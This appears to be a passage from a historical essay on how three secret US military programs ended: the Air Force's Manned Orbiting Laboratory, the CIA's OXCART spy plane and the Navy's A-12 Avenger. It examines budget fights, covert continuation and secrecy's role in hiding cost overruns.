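That increase shows the problem with a partial cut. By April the contractors had about 80 percent of their peak workforce on the job, test hardware was moving between factories, and the program was spending about $45 million a month. Much of that money kept skilled teams together, whether or not they came closer to a launch. The drafters calculated that MOL could spend about $350 million in fiscal year 1970 and "virtually stand still". The total cost would then rise by at least that amount, because all the remaining work would still have to be done. Even cutting $75 million from the year's budget would delay the first launch by five months and add perhaps $150 million to the final bill.

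Nixon's figure of $360 million was thus almost exactly the amount at which MOL would make no progress. The drafters wanted Laird to tell Nixon either to fund MOL properly or to end the public program and continue only the camera, but the draft ends with "I recommend" followed by a blank.

The Air Force was taking a risk by arguing that the cheap compromise was the worst choice, because the obvious alternative for a president looking for savings was to cancel MOL. Seamans had already advised Packard in March to either fund the program at close to $556 million or terminate it.

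### The meeting of 17 May

News of the dispute leaked in early May. *Aviation Week*, a trade magazine, reported that budget cuts threatened MOL, which it openly called a "reconnaissance satellite". Seamans told the Senate space committee that years of underfunding had hurt the program, and that when he arrived at the Pentagon he had asked whether its budget should go up.

Nixon agreed to hear the Air Force in person, and on Saturday 17 May Laird, Seamans and Stewart went to the White House. Stewart's record, in NRO's *Meeting with the President re MOL* (1969), lists only four others present: Nixon, his national security adviser Henry Kissinger, Mayo, and Dr. Schlesinger.

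Seamans did most of the talking. He told Nixon that the government had spent about $1.3 billion on MOL, that finishing it would cost another $1.9 billion, and that about 65,000 people were working on it in some way. (The lower development costs in the April draft seem to leave out the launches.) He showed pictures of missiles to explain why analysts needed sharper images, and he strongly emphasized what astronauts could do. He said cancelling MOL would be a "bitter pill" for the Air Force and for him personally, and offered to find $250 million elsewhere in the Air Force budget to keep it going.

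When Nixon asked Stewart for his opinion, Stewart predicted that after a treaty with the Soviet Union, the President would be "pushing us to accelerate MOL" because he would want proof that Moscow was complying. As the group left, Seamans reminded Nixon that 1971 would be the most expensive year. Nixon said he understood, but that 1970 was his immediate concern.

Berger could not establish when Nixon decided. He thought Seamans's remark about the bitter pill had some effect, though not the one Seamans wanted. On 4 June Nixon denounced the military's critics in a speech at the Air Force Academy, apparently to soften the news of the cancellation, which his audience had not yet heard. The next day Foster told Stewart by telephone that the President was ending the program, except for the automatic camera system.

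### The secret letters and the public notice

The Pentagon had five days to prepare. Stewart instructed General Bleymaier, who ran MOL's Systems Office in Los Angeles, to keep the news from his staff until the end of work on Monday 9 June. Stewart ordered the message center to put a single copy of one cable in a sealed envelope, deliver it only to Bleymaier and destroy all other copies. The contractors would hear on Tuesday morning. At about 10:30 Laird would tell a Senate subcommittee, and Packard would tell the press.

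Packard's formal order of 9 June ended MOL "except for those camera system elements useful for incorporation into an unmanned satellite system". It assigned about $75 million in additional closing costs to the open Air Force budget, and $175 million for the camera and a possible new spacecraft to the classified one.

Packard also signed secret letters to the chairmen of the House and Senate Armed Services and Appropriations committees: Mendel Rivers, John Stennis, George Mahon and Richard Russell. The text is the same for all four in the NRO's 1969 copies. Packard reminded each chairman that MOL's main purpose had always been to photograph Soviet and Chinese weapons. He explained that automatic equipment had improved and that using the camera in an unmanned satellite would be much cheaper, saving about $275 million in the coming year and $300 million in the year after. The public announcement,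 he wrote, "will indicate that the entire program has been cancelled", while work on the camera would continue covertly.

The open notice that the Air Force sent to Congress on 10 June, now in the NRO's 1969 termination papers, did not mention a camera. It said that MOL was ending because cheaper unmanned spacecraft could carry out most of the Pentagon's essential missions in space, and because MOL's "experimental equipment" and its lessons about people in orbit were worth less than other programs. An accompanying list of the main contractors named dozens of companies from Alabama to Wisconsin but omitted Eastman Kodak, which had almost 1,700 people working on MOL.

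The officials misled people mainly by leaving things out. Hardly anything in the notice was false: unmanned satellites were cheaper, and the Air Force was ending the program called MOL. A draft press release even disclosed that some of its technology would go into other unmanned programs.

One draft answer for the press went further. If a reporter asked which experimental hardware would continue, the suggested reply was "We have not determined the answer to that." Other papers in the same bundle, which NRO has released, show that the same officials were planning to continue the camera. Laird's staff had also drafted a letter asking the four chairmen not to probe "too deeply" into the MOL experiments in front of their full committees, but Packard left that request out of the letters he signed.

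Despite the deception, the four chairmen whose committees would vote on the secret money knew what it was for. Any other member of Congress who read only the notice would have had no reason to look for the money.

### What became of the camera

The announcement of 10 June ended only the manned part of MOL "in reality", according to a close-out report in the NRO's files. Instructions released by the NRO show that Stewart had told Bleymaier the weekend before to stop work on the crew's equipment, the Gemini capsule and the new Titan IIIM rocket. Software work could continue, more slowly, if it clearly applied to the camera in an unmanned craft. The camera would probably go on HEXAGON's spacecraft, according to a note of 8 June in the NRO's 1969 files. The aerospace company Lockheed had already studied how to mount it there.

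On 18 June McLucas (1969) sent a cable to the two Air Force offices involved, explaining how to continue the work in secret. The Special Projects office, which ran unmanned spy satellites, would sign new contracts with Kodak and General Electric when the MOL office ended the old ones, if possible before the end of June. It would run the work as a numbered study under separate security rules. Kodak was to reduce its staff quickly but in an orderly way, so that nobody would connect the company with MOL.

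McLucas assigned $15 million from MOL's 1970 funds to the first camera contracts, which covered July and August, although MOL had just officially ended. Congress was meanwhile hearing that MOL's remaining funds would pay for severance, settlements and other closing costs. McLucas budgeted about $60 million more for the rest of the fiscal year, bringing the total to about $75 million, well short of the $175 million in Packard's order. He also reported in his cable a "general belief" in Washington that development of an unmanned satellite would not start before fiscal year 1971.

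Nobody ever built that satellite, and some of Berger's details suggest that the plan was already fading by autumn. On 29 September Seamans approved the transfer of equipment for the image velocity sensor, which the unmanned camera needed, to an Air Force laboratory. In January 1970 NASA hired Kodak to study whether astronomers could use MOL's optical hardware, which Kodak had in storage. MOL therefore continued covertly for some months before the work stopped.

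### Reaction, layoffs and the bill

Few members of Congress objected. One who did, Howard Cannon of Nevada, told the Senate that it was "unfair to the taxpayer" to throw away $1.3 billion, and described MOL as "the most advanced surveillance system yet conceived". Like *Aviation Week*, he publicly discussed MOL's surveillance purpose, which witnesses had avoided mentioning for years.

The administration apparently hoped that giving up MOL would help Safeguard. At his press conference Packard suggested that the cancellation should satisfy the demand for further large cuts in military research. The next day Thomas McIntyre of New Hampshire, who chaired the Senate subcommittee on research and development, said he was not ready to accept that ending MOL was "enough economizing". The Senate approved Safeguard on 6 August by a single vote. The cancellation might have mattered with a margin that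 small, but Berger does not name any senator it won over.

Packard's explanation also prompted questions from people who did not know the secret. On 2 July, a House subcommittee that reviewed NASA's work on space applications wrote to Foster to ask about Packard's remark on automated satellites. The letter is in the NRO's 1969 files.

Later that summer Seamans told the Senate Appropriations Committee that the administration had cancelled MOL "over the objections of the Air Force, including the Secretary". Russell, the chairman, said he could have understood a postponement, but had not known that the country had "totally cancelled" military exploration of space by astronauts. Russell was one of the four men Packard had written to in June.

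The program ended quickly for the contractors. The table compares Berger's staff counts with the layoffs that the April draft had predicted if the camera alone continued.

| Contractor | MOL staff, 10 June | MOL staff, 30 September | Layoffs predicted in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDonnell Douglas (station and capsule) | 6,263 | 369 | 5,500 |
| General Electric (camera controls) | 2,628 | 304 | 1,000 |
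| Martin and partners (Titan IIIM rocket) | 2,391 | 140 | 2,600 |
| Eastman Kodak (camera) | 1,684 | 84 | 300 |

Together the four groups shrank from about 13,000 people to 900 in less than four months, though not all of these were layoffs, because some people moved to other work. The numbers at Kodak and General Electric fell much further than the April draft had predicted. Perhaps the companies stopped counting people as MOL staff once they joined the secret contracts, or the camera work was already much smaller than planned, or both.

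Susan Kasparian, a high school student in California whose father had lost his job, wrote to Laird to ask why. "I don't notice anyone cancelling the government," she added. An officer in the MOL office drafted a reply about the need to reduce federal spending, which could hardly have mentioned the camera because it was secret.

Eight of the program's astronauts went to NASA, along with MOL's space suits, its feeding system and a simulator of the laboratory that, with its computer, had cost about $30 million. NASA planned to use the simulator for its Orbital Workshop, the project that critics had accused MOL of duplicating. In *MOL Termination*, Stewart (1969) told McDonnell Douglas to end all its subcontracts at Huntington Beach except three, which covered waste management, life support and the computer. Those suppliers had to stop work while NASA decided whether it wanted anything from them.

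The long argument in Washington made closing MOL more expensive. Seamans had warned in March that the Pentagon would have to stop MOL by mid-April to pay all the closing costs out of the budget for the fiscal year ending 30 June. MOL was spending $45 million a month, so the two months between Nixon's first decision and the announcement used up roughly another $90 million. The contractors then asked for $137 million to close out their work. The Air Force rejected their demand for full fees, and by the end of the year it expected the $125 million in the 1970 budget to be enough.

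Sources disagree slightly on the total cost. On 10 June Stewart told a House subcommittee that the Air Force had spent $1.3 billion on development since September 1966 and $46 million on land and buildings at Vandenberg, and would need about $125 million to pay off the contractors. Berger gives the sum as $1.54 billion, although these rounded figures add up to $1.47 billion. The summary on the NRO's *Declassified Records* page gives $1.56 billion. The two totals may cover different periods, since Stewart counted from the start of engineering work and the NRO counts the five and a half years from the announcement in 1963. This is a guess, because neither source shows how its total was calculated.

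### Could the Air Force have saved it?

People in and around the MOL office argued afterwards about what they should have done. Berger records two main views, and secrecy is not blamed in either.

Some thought the Air Force should have flown astronauts early, without the camera, as General Harry Evans had suggested in March 1966. They believed a station already in orbit would have been harder to cancel. That may be right, because a crew in space would have given the public something to care about. But a station without a camera would have looked even more like NASA's, and flying it would not have answered Mayo's objection that the photographs cost too much.

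Others pointed to a warning from January 1964, when General Momyer told a meeting of the Air Staff that he worried about "putting all the Air Force man-in-space eggs in the reconnaissance basket." He wanted the Air Force to look for other missions, but it never found one that the Secretary of Defense's office would accept. Even in June 1969, the draft answers for the press included an admission that some of the country's best minds had worked for years without finding a major new military role for people in space.

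Berger blamed the Vietnam War, which left too little money for MOL in its most expensive years, and the argument from the CIA and the Bureau of the Budget that unmanned satellites could do the job for less. The war explains why Nixon wanted to cancel something large, but not why he chose MOL, because on 9 April he had decided to cancel HEXAGON and keep MOL on a smaller budget. Between then and June, Helms and Packard appealed to keep HEXAGON, Mayo showed that ending MOL would save as much, and Seamans failed to convince Nixon that sharper pictures were worth the extra cost.

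## The CIA's OXCART spy plane, ended in secret in 1968

A year before the Pentagon announced the end of MOL, the CIA shut down OXCART, a spy plane program that the government had paid for out of secret accounts and whose existence it had never admitted. The CIA put the surviving aircraft into a hangar in California and made no public announcement.

Lockheed designed the plane, the A-12, to replace the U-2. People in the program called it by the program's code name, OXCART. It carried one pilot and a large camera, and it cruised above 80,000 feet at three times the speed of sound. Lockheed had to build it mostly of titanium because air friction heated its skin to more than 500 degrees Fahrenheit. In November 1963 the CIA's director told President Johnson that the government had spent $400 million on the 15 aircraft then on order for the CIA and the Air Force and would need $300 million more,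 according to Robarge's *Archangel* (2012).

Robarge was the CIA's chief historian. McIninch, a CIA officer, wrote the other main account, *The Oxcart Story*, while the plane was still secret. Both men admired the aircraft and tell the story mainly from the CIA's side.

The program's managers took great care to keep it secret. Nevada law required contractors' staff who stayed in the state for more than 48 hours to be reported by name, but it exempted government employees, so the CIA appointed all the contractors' staff who went to its desert test site as government consultants. When a Greyhound bus scraped a crate containing part of an aircraft, the managers quickly paid nearly $5,000 for the damage to avoid an insurance inquiry. When one of the planes crashed in Utah in 1963, officials told the press that it was an F-105 fighter.

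Johnson disclosed part of the secret in February 1964. The Air Force had ordered its own versions of the plane, and the Pentagon was finding it hard to explain the spending. Johnson announced a fast experimental jet called the "A-11" but did not mention the CIA's plane. He said the Air Force was testing the jet as an interceptor at Edwards Air Force Base in California. None were there yet, so officials hurriedly flew two in. The Air Force's two-seat reconnaissance version, the SR-71, also became public and eventually replaced OXCART.

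### A plane with no approved missions

By the time OXCART was ready in November 1965, it had lost its original purpose of photographing the Soviet Union. President Kennedy had said publicly that the United States would not resume flights over Soviet territory, and satellites were now taking the pictures. The CIA prepared OXCART for flights over Cuba, but the U-2 proved good enough there.

The agency then asked to base the plane on the Japanese island of Okinawa, which the United States governed, and fly it over North Vietnam and China. The 303 Committee, a group under the National Security Council that reviewed sensitive intelligence operations, turned down five such requests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the CIA. Officials from the State and Defense departments argued that the need for better intelligence was not urgent enough to justify risking a political dispute over the base or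 showing hostile countries what the plane could do. In August 1966 Johnson agreed with them.

### Three votes to one

In November 1965, the same month the CIA declared OXCART ready, the Bureau of the Budget questioned the need for both the OXCART fleet and the similar SR-71 fleet. The Bureau, which later pressed for MOL's cancellation, recommended closing OXCART by September 1966 and buying no more SR-71s. Secretary of Defense McNamara declined to consider the proposal, probably because the SR-71 would not be ready by then.

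The Bureau tried again the following summer by proposing a joint study. The study group included William Fischer of the Bureau, Herbert Benington of the Pentagon and John Parangosky, a senior OXCART manager at the CIA. They arrived at three main options:

1. Keep both fleets at their current size.
2. Store all the OXCART aircraft and let the CIA share the Air Force's SR-71s.
3. End OXCART in January 1968 and give its missions to the Air Force, assuming that the SR-71 was ready by September 1967.

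The group issued its report on 25 November 1966, according to *Bureau of the Budget, Department of Defense, Central Intelligence Agency Study Group*, a covering note by a senior CIA official, Duckett (1966). The CIA withheld the attached study when it released the note, and neither McIninch nor Robarge gives the cost of any option. Savings were the main reason for ending OXCART, but these accounts don't show how much officials expected to save.

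On 12 December four officials met at the Bureau to vote. Bureau director Charles Schultze, Deputy Secretary of Defense Cyrus Vance and Johnson's science adviser, Donald Hornig, chose the third option. Helms, who had become the CIA's director that year, voted instead for sharing the SR-71s, which would also have put OXCART into storage.

Helms changed his mind within days. On 20 December Helms (1966) wrote to Schultze that new data on the SR-71's altitude and range were "of real concern" to him, and that he had misgivings about its electronic defenses. He asked Schultze to send nothing to the President until they could meet in January, but Schultze's memorandum went to Johnson anyway.

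On 27 December, Helms's deputy, Rufus Taylor, made a last attempt to save OXCART by objecting to Schultze's draft in a note to Walt Rostow, the President's national security adviser. He wrote that the two planes were not yet "essentially interchangeable", because OXCART had been fully operational for a year and the SR-71 was not operational at all (Taylor, 1966, *Advanced Reconnaissance Aircraft*). The next day Johnson accepted the majority's recommendation and ordered the program to end by 1 January 1968.

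Taylor was right, but the plan already allowed for the delay by keeping OXCART available for another year. Helms's doubts about the SR-71's performance were more serious, because waiting might not resolve them. He raised them late, after a study in which his own agency had taken part.

Some people at the CIA agreed with the decision. The executive officer of the office that ran OXCART had suggested in 1966 that the agency consider giving up the program because the 303 Committee would not let the plane fly. On 3 January 1967, in the CIA's *A Hard and Realistic Look at Future Realignment and Reorganization of OSA* (1967), he called the reasoning behind Johnson's order generally "valid and realistic." He wanted the office to concentrate on the U-2 and cut its staff by at least 60 percent before the Bureau or anyone else forced changes on it.

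### First missions after the cancellation

OXCART flew its first operational mission five months after Johnson had ordered its end. His order gave the CIA a year to close the program, and during that time the crews had to be able to deploy to East Asia within 15 days. In the spring of 1967 officials began to worry that North Vietnam might secretly install missiles capable of hitting the South, and Johnson asked for a way to find out. The SR-71 was not yet ready. OXCART had a better camera than the U-2 or the available drones and was harder to shoot down. At Johnson's weekly lunch on 16 May, Helms suggested using OXCART, and Johnson approved.

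Johnson's decision in May to use aircraft the government had already bought was consistent with his decision in December not to keep paying for a second fleet.

The first plane took off from Okinawa in heavy rain on 31 May. It crossed North Vietnam in less than nine minutes and photographed 70 of the country's 190 known anti-aircraft missile sites. By mid-July the CIA was confident that North Vietnam had none of the missiles Johnson feared. OXCART flew 29 missions in all, 24 of them over North Vietnam, and Robarge counts 27 as successful. On 30 October 1967 North Vietnam fired at least six missiles at one of the planes, and a piece of debris lodged near its fuel tank. Helms suspended the flights until December.

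In January 1968 North Korea seized the *Pueblo*, an American spy ship, and Johnson considered air strikes. Three days later an OXCART pilot photographed the ship in a bay north of Wonsan and found no sign that North Korea was preparing for war. Rostow later recalled that the administration gave up the idea of an attack because bombing would probably have killed the captured crew.

Robarge judges that OXCART "performed superbly" on these missions but added little to the CIA's knowledge of the Soviet Union and China. He also concludes that it was expensive to operate, because each flight needed tanker aircraft, special fuel and several hundred people.

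### The appeal

The missions gave Helms a stronger case. On 6 June 1967, six days after the first mission, CIA officials showed Alexander Flax, the director of the NRO, a budget for closing OXCART and another for running it all year, according to the CIA's *Meeting with Dr. Flax on 6 June 1967* (1967). Flax was to find out which budget they should follow. Over the next few months, Rostow, two presidential advisory boards and some members of Congress expressed doubts about ending the program.

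The CIA and the Air Force held a contest in the autumn to settle whether OXCART or the SR-71 was the better plane. Crews flew both along the same three routes near the Mississippi River, about an hour apart, and analysts compared the data they collected. The result was inconclusive. OXCART's camera covered a wider strip of ground in finer detail, but the SR-71 also carried radar and other sensors that OXCART lacked. The results from those sensors were not yet very good.

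Duckett, by then the CIA's deputy director for science and technology, was more certain. In December he told Helms that OXCART photographed a strip 63 miles wide, while the comparable SR-71 cameras covered 23 miles at about the same resolution. The Air Force would therefore need two to three times as many flights, and he thought each target would cost at least three times as much to cover. These estimates came from one of the two competing sides, but Duckett was more balanced about the planes' defenses. In the CIA's *OXCART/SR-71 Information for EXCOM Meeting* (1967), he admitted that new jamming equipment might remove OXCART's advantage if it worked as planned, but he considered it foolish to send the SR-71 over North Vietnam before anyone had tested that equipment properly.

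The administration postponed the closure, and in late December the Pentagon agreed to keep five OXCART aircraft flying until 30 June 1968. Duckett reported that the program had already let 101 people go and was running short of spare parts. He also said that contractors were losing employees who did not want to tie their careers to "a dying program", and he warned that another short extension might do more harm than good. In February the Air Force ordered Lockheed to destroy the tooling for the whole family of aircraft, which made it much harder to build replacements for either fleet.

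The argument continued through the winter. On 3 January the CIA sent the NRO comments on five ways to operate the two fleets, according to the CIA's *OXCART and SR-71 Operation* (1968). A new study in the spring proposed four options, ranging from an Air Force takeover to leaving OXCART at its own base under the CIA. One option would have saved money by storing eight SR-71s. Helms asked why the study had not applied the same saving to the other options. His question was fair, because the omission made his preferred option look more expensive.

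On 16 May 1968 the new Secretary of Defense, Clark Clifford, reaffirmed the decision to end OXCART. President Johnson confirmed it on 21 May. A pilot flew the last plane to storage a month later.

### How much the substitute explains

The main decisions followed the SR-71's progress closely.

| Date | Decision about OXCART | State of the SR-71 |
|---|---|---|
| After November 1965 | McNamara rejects closure by September 1966 | Not expected to be ready by then |
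| December 1966 | Johnson orders closure by January 1968 | Expected in September 1967 |
| Late 1967 | The administration extends the program to June 1968 | Late, with unproven jamming equipment |
| May 1968 | Clifford and Johnson confirm closure | Flying over North Vietnam since 21 March |

Officials postponed closing OXCART while they had no replacement, and confirmed the closure two months after its replacement, the SR-71, began flying missions. OXCART's good record over Vietnam probably helped its defenders, but the SR-71's delays may have helped them more.

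Officials most likely kept the SR-71 instead of OXCART because it could do both planes' jobs. The Air Force had bought the SR-71 to survey enemy territory after a nuclear exchange, which required sensors that OXCART lacked. The SR-71 could also take over OXCART's flights, even if it needed more of them.

That left Helms with the argument that the country needed a spy plane under civilian control. Duckett conceded that this argument was "difficult to make" in the CIA's *PFIAB Discussion of OXCART Phase-Out* (1967), his notes for an October meeting with the President's intelligence advisory board. Two months later, he argued that the government might sometimes approve a civilian flight when it would refuse a military one, depending on who sat on the 303 Committee. The plane's history gave him little support, because the committee had repeatedly refused to let civilians fly it.

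OXCART's end was more like a transfer than a covert continuation. The CIA lost the mission, and the Air Force took it over with the SR-71, which the public already knew about. The Air Force could reuse little from OXCART except the engines, and OXCART's main camera was too big for the SR-71.

The SR-71 faced the same argument even though it was public. Its crews had flown 3,551 operational sorties by the end of 1989, but in the late 1980s congressional staff and senior Air Force officers wanted to retire it because it cost too much for what it added beyond satellites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

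### What secrecy did

Secrecy kept OXCART's cancellation quiet, but the process still took about 31 months from the Bureau's first memorandum to the last flight. The more than 2,000 government and contractor employees who faced dismissal or reassignment could not protest in public. Lockheed had less reason than most contractors to complain because it also built the SR-71.

Managers of a secret program can often limit what its critics know, but OXCART's managers could not do this easily. The Bureau's staff knew about both fleets and sat on the study group with the CIA. The Air Force had a rival plane and strong reason to challenge the CIA's claims. Few secret programs have a competitor so similar that officials can fly the two over the same ground and compare the photographs.

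The CIA could still appeal, but only to people who already knew the secret. It appealed for 17 months after Johnson's order, through his advisers, the Pentagon and the advisory boards, and delayed the program's end by about six months. In an open dispute, it could have told voters about the *Pueblo* photographs, but the SR-71's supporters could also have asked publicly why the CIA needed its own air fleet.

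Some members of Congress knew about OXCART. When Johnson announced the "A-11" in 1964, he said that the appropriate members had been kept fully informed. Mendel Rivers, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, knew about the program, but the CIA told him about its cancellation only after Clifford had decided. John Maury, the agency's legislative counsel, went to see the committee's chief counsel, John Blandford, at 7:15 a.m. on 21 May and then spoke to Rivers. Johnson confirmed the decision at lunch that day.

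Rivers complained that the agency did not keep him informed and asked why it was suddenly cancelling the program. Maury said the reasons were mainly budgetary. Rivers asked whether an OXCART plane had ever been shot down, and Maury said no, but that one had been lost in a training accident. McIninch records four crashes by then. Maury may not have known about the others. Rivers had no easy way to check, because officials had kept two of the crashes out of the news and passed off the other two as accidents involving different aircraft.

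According to Maury's record, the CIA's *Meeting with Chairman Rivers and Chief Counsel Blandford of House Armed Services* (1968), Rivers said he was seriously considering "bringing the problem into the open" and would take full responsibility for the breach of security. He evidently did not do so, since the plane was still classified when McIninch wrote his account. Rivers also asked for a complete history of the program for Blandford to keep in his safe. On 4 June another OXCART plane disappeared over the Pacific with its pilot, Jack Weeks, and officials announced the loss as that of an SR-71. Three weeks later, at a secret ceremony in Nevada, the pilots' wives learned what their husbands had been flying.

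## The Navy's Avenger stealth aircraft, cancelled in 1991

The Navy's Avenger, a stealth attack aircraft, faced much less scrutiny than OXCART, whose managers had to argue with budget staff and Air Force officers who knew enough to challenge them. (Both planes were officially designated A-12, but they were unrelated.) By July 1989 a Navy analyst was forecasting that the Avenger would cost over $200 million more than its contract allowed. Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney did not realize how serious the problem was until June 1990, five weeks after he had reassured Congress about the program. In January 1991 he refused to rescue it, and the Navy cancelled it.

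### A secret plane at a fixed price

In 1984 the Pentagon directed the Navy to replace its carrier-based bomber, the A-6 Intruder, by 1994. The replacement, the Avenger, was a special access program from the start, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). Unlike the CIA with OXCART, the Pentagon did not hide the plane's existence, and by 1990 Cheney was discussing it with Congress.

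McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics won the development contract on 13 January 1988. They agreed to build eight test aircraft and to fly the first in June 1990. The contract set a target price of $4.379 billion and a ceiling of $4.777 billion. The Navy and the companies would share any costs between those two figures, and the companies would pay everything above the ceiling.

The fixed price was supposed to protect taxpayers, but it also gave the companies a reason to hide an overrun. They billed the Navy monthly for up to 80 percent of their allowable costs. Once the estimated final cost passed the ceiling, the government had to reduce those payments. In September 1990, it estimated the final cost at $5.35 billion and cut its payment by almost 10 percent. Chester Paul Beach, the Navy lawyer who later investigated the program, wrote that the companies' need for cash "would create an incentive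 to be optimistic".

The companies were soon in trouble. They lacked experience with the composite materials that the stealth aircraft needed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991). They had also allowed only nine months to get from design to assembly, instead of the usual fourteen. The two partners were on opposing teams in the competition to build the Air Force's next fighter, and a Pentagon analyst said they would not share technology that could have helped the Avenger. The plane was more than 3,800 pounds over its specified weight by the summer of 1989 and 8,000 pounds over by January 1991.

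### The warnings of 1989

The Navy had good information about the program's costs. Every month the contractors reported how much they had spent and how much of the planned work they had finished. Debbie D'Angelo, the program's lead cost analyst, used these reports to forecast the final cost. A teaching case published by IMA, an association of management accountants, describes her forecasts in detail.

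Her method used the cost performance index, which is the planned cost of the work finished so far divided by its actual cost. By late 1990 the Avenger's index was 0.71, so each dollar spent had bought 71 cents' worth of planned work. Dividing the budget for the whole job by the index gives a simple forecast of its final cost.

The forecast depends on which months the analyst counts. If performance is getting worse, an index covering the whole contract produces a lower forecast than one based on recent months, because it includes the better early months. D'Angelo's office had her put only the whole-contract forecast in her official reports. Her supervisor told Beach's investigators that this gave the program manager "maximum flexibility in representing his program".

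The manager was Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, an aviation engineer with three advanced degrees. D'Angelo also gave him a range of higher forecasts, but Elberfeld used lower figures in his quarterly reports to the Pentagon. The table shows how far each warning got. John Betti, who appears in it twice, was the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer.

| Date | Who made the forecast | Forecast cost of development | What happened to it |
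|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1989 | D'Angelo | $4.575 billion, or about $5 billion at worst | Elberfeld reported $4.12 billion in February and $4.415 billion in May |
| July 1989 | D'Angelo | Over $200 million above the ceiling | Elberfeld repeated his May figure in August |
| October 1989 | Tom Hafer, Pentagon comptroller's office | At least $500 million above the ceiling | The comptroller withdrew it after Betti and the Secretary of the Navy objected |
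| March 1990 | Gary Christle, Betti's staff | At least $1 billion above the ceiling | Betti did not press Cheney about it |
| April or May 1990 | The contractors | At or above the ceiling | An admiral kept it from the Navy's acquisition chief |

D'Angelo complained several times to her supervisor, but as far as she could tell he did nothing.

Secrecy made Hafer's work much harder. In August 1989 he visited McDonnell Douglas and found that production had not started and that less than half the tooling was ready. He then sent the Avenger office about six pages of questions. Because the program was special access, the office refused to send him written answers, and he had to read them there without taking notes. D'Angelo could show him cost data but was under orders not to discuss it. When he told her what he had concluded from the numbers, she nodded slightly.

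Hafer drafted a budget decision that would have presented the overrun to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. Betti and the Secretary of the Navy disagreed with the draft, and the comptroller withdrew it before it reached the Deputy Secretary.

In January 1990 a team from the Pentagon's Cost Analysis Improvement Group, which makes independent cost estimates, visited the General Dynamics plant in Fort Worth. Before leaving, team members had to hand their notes to the company for a security review. The company lost one set and later decided that the missing notes had contained nothing classified. The Defense Department's Inspector General found that the procedure appeared to follow the rules, but objected to any system that gave a contractor control over the notes of officials checking its work.

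Some information went unshared for more ordinary reasons. Jo Ann Vines, an analyst from the same Pentagon group, asked D'Angelo at a briefing whether other cost estimates existed. D'Angelo had instructions to provide only the official ones. She said yes but did not offer the others, and Vines did not ask to see them. The Pentagon had assigned Vines to collect data on the Avenger, so special access rules do not seem to explain why she didn't get the estimates.

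### Cheney's review and his assurance to Congress

In December 1989, as the Soviet threat receded, Cheney ordered a review of four expensive aircraft: the Avenger, the B-2 bomber, the C-17 transport and the Air Force's new fighter. The Navy and the contractors assured the reviewers that the Avenger would fly by early 1991 and stay under its price ceiling.

Betti's deputy, Donald Yockey, wanted someone to check the costs. Gary Christle's office already did this for other large contracts, and it often found problems before the armed services revealed them. Wayne Abba, who worked for Christle, recalls that classification had prevented the office from checking the Avenger (Abba (2026), in *The A-12 Cost Overrun*). The Navy had been sending the contractors' cost reports to the Secretary of Defense's office every quarter, but staff there kept them under special access rules, so the department's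 own cost specialists could not read them.

Christle's office gained access to the reports on 26 March 1990, and the first analyst to see them told Christle that the contract was a disaster. Christle compared the figures with those of earlier aircraft at similar stages, and within a day or two he concluded that development would cost at least $1 billion more than the ceiling. Navy officials found his presentation "compelling" but pointed out that he had only just seen the data and knew little about the program.

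On 28 March Christle's superior, John Christie, told Cheney that the Avenger might exceed the ceiling by a few hundred million dollars. On 5 April Christie raised the figure to $1 billion. But nobody at either briefing told Cheney that the estimate should affect his decision. Betti had learned of the estimate the day before the second briefing and did not treat it as a serious warning. He later explained that he considered Christle very knowledgeable but "a new kid on the block" on the Avenger.

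Betti wanted to phone the heads of the two companies immediately. Christle, Christie and Yockey advised him to wait because the government was negotiating changes to the contract. When he phoned on 13 April, both companies told him they expected to stay within the ceiling. The head of General Dynamics later told investigators he had thought an overrun of $100 million to $300 million was possible. On 17 April Betti wrote to Cheney that the Avenger was the only one of the four aircraft with a cost or schedule risk. He passed on the companies' assurances but left out his own staff's estimate.

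On 26 April Cheney told the House Armed Services Committee that the Avenger "appears to be reasonably well-handled at this point". He reduced the planned Navy purchase from 858 aircraft to 620 but kept the program.

By then the contractors were changing their story. Elberfeld told investigators that the contractors first admitted a probable overrun on 4 May. But Beach's report recorded Elberfeld telling his superiors that the contractors had acknowledged being "at or over ceiling" on 25 April, the day before Cheney testified.

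Elberfeld took the news to his superiors in May. Rear Admiral John Calvert, who supervised the program, did not want to pass it on to Gerald Cann, the Navy's acquisition chief. "I'm not going to take a problem to [Cann] without a solution," he reportedly said, because Cann might choose a solution Calvert disliked. Elberfeld suggested briefing Cann candidly. Calvert told him to reduce his points to two pages, which somebody cut to one, and finally told him not to bring the paper at all. When Elberfeld met with Cann to discuss buying the first six production aircraft, he did not mention the overrun, as Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts.

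On 31 May the Navy ordered those six aircraft for $1.198 billion. The next day the contractors told the Navy that the first flight would be late, that they could not afford the overrun, and that the plane would not meet some of its specifications.

### Whom the investigators blamed

In July 1990 the Secretary of the Navy, Lawrence Garrett, asked Beach, one of the Navy's most senior lawyers, to find out why Cheney's review had missed these problems. Beach's team interviewed 60 people, collected about 9,000 documents and finished on 28 November. Christle, the analyst whose warning officials had ignored, was on the team and drafted the parts of its report about costs.

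Beach mostly blamed people who had access to the program. He concluded that the existing controls would have revealed the problems if officials had used them properly. In his view, the contractors should have reported the likely overrun during Cheney's review, and Elberfeld's forecasts were "unreasonably optimistic". The head of the Naval Air Systems Command had not supervised the contract adequately, and Calvert had failed to keep Cann informed. However, Beach accepted Elberfeld's claim that he had repeatedly warned his superiors about "major challenges in the program".

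Beach found that government auditors and contract officers at both companies had failed to check bills against the work done. He said the companies had also "fostered the illusion" of passing milestones when they had only postponed important work, and the Navy had approved this. A later audit found that the government had overpaid by $227 million because the bills relied on outdated estimates. The Navy recovered the money by reducing later payments.

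Secrecy was a smaller part of the inquiry's recommendations. Abba lists six important ones on cost control, and only one dealt with oversight gaps caused by security rules. Another asked the Pentagon to reward program managers for showing the full range of risks. People had little to gain at the time from telling the truth about the Avenger, and both Hafer and D'Angelo later received lower performance ratings, according to congressional investigators cited by IMA.

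Air & Space Forces Magazine gave secrecy more weight. It listed "excessive secrecy" among four causes that investigators and officials had identified. The other three were protective Navy officials, a timid bureaucracy and optimistic contractors. Security rules had kept some of Cheney's and Garrett's staff away from the program, and people had passed on information orally instead of in writing.

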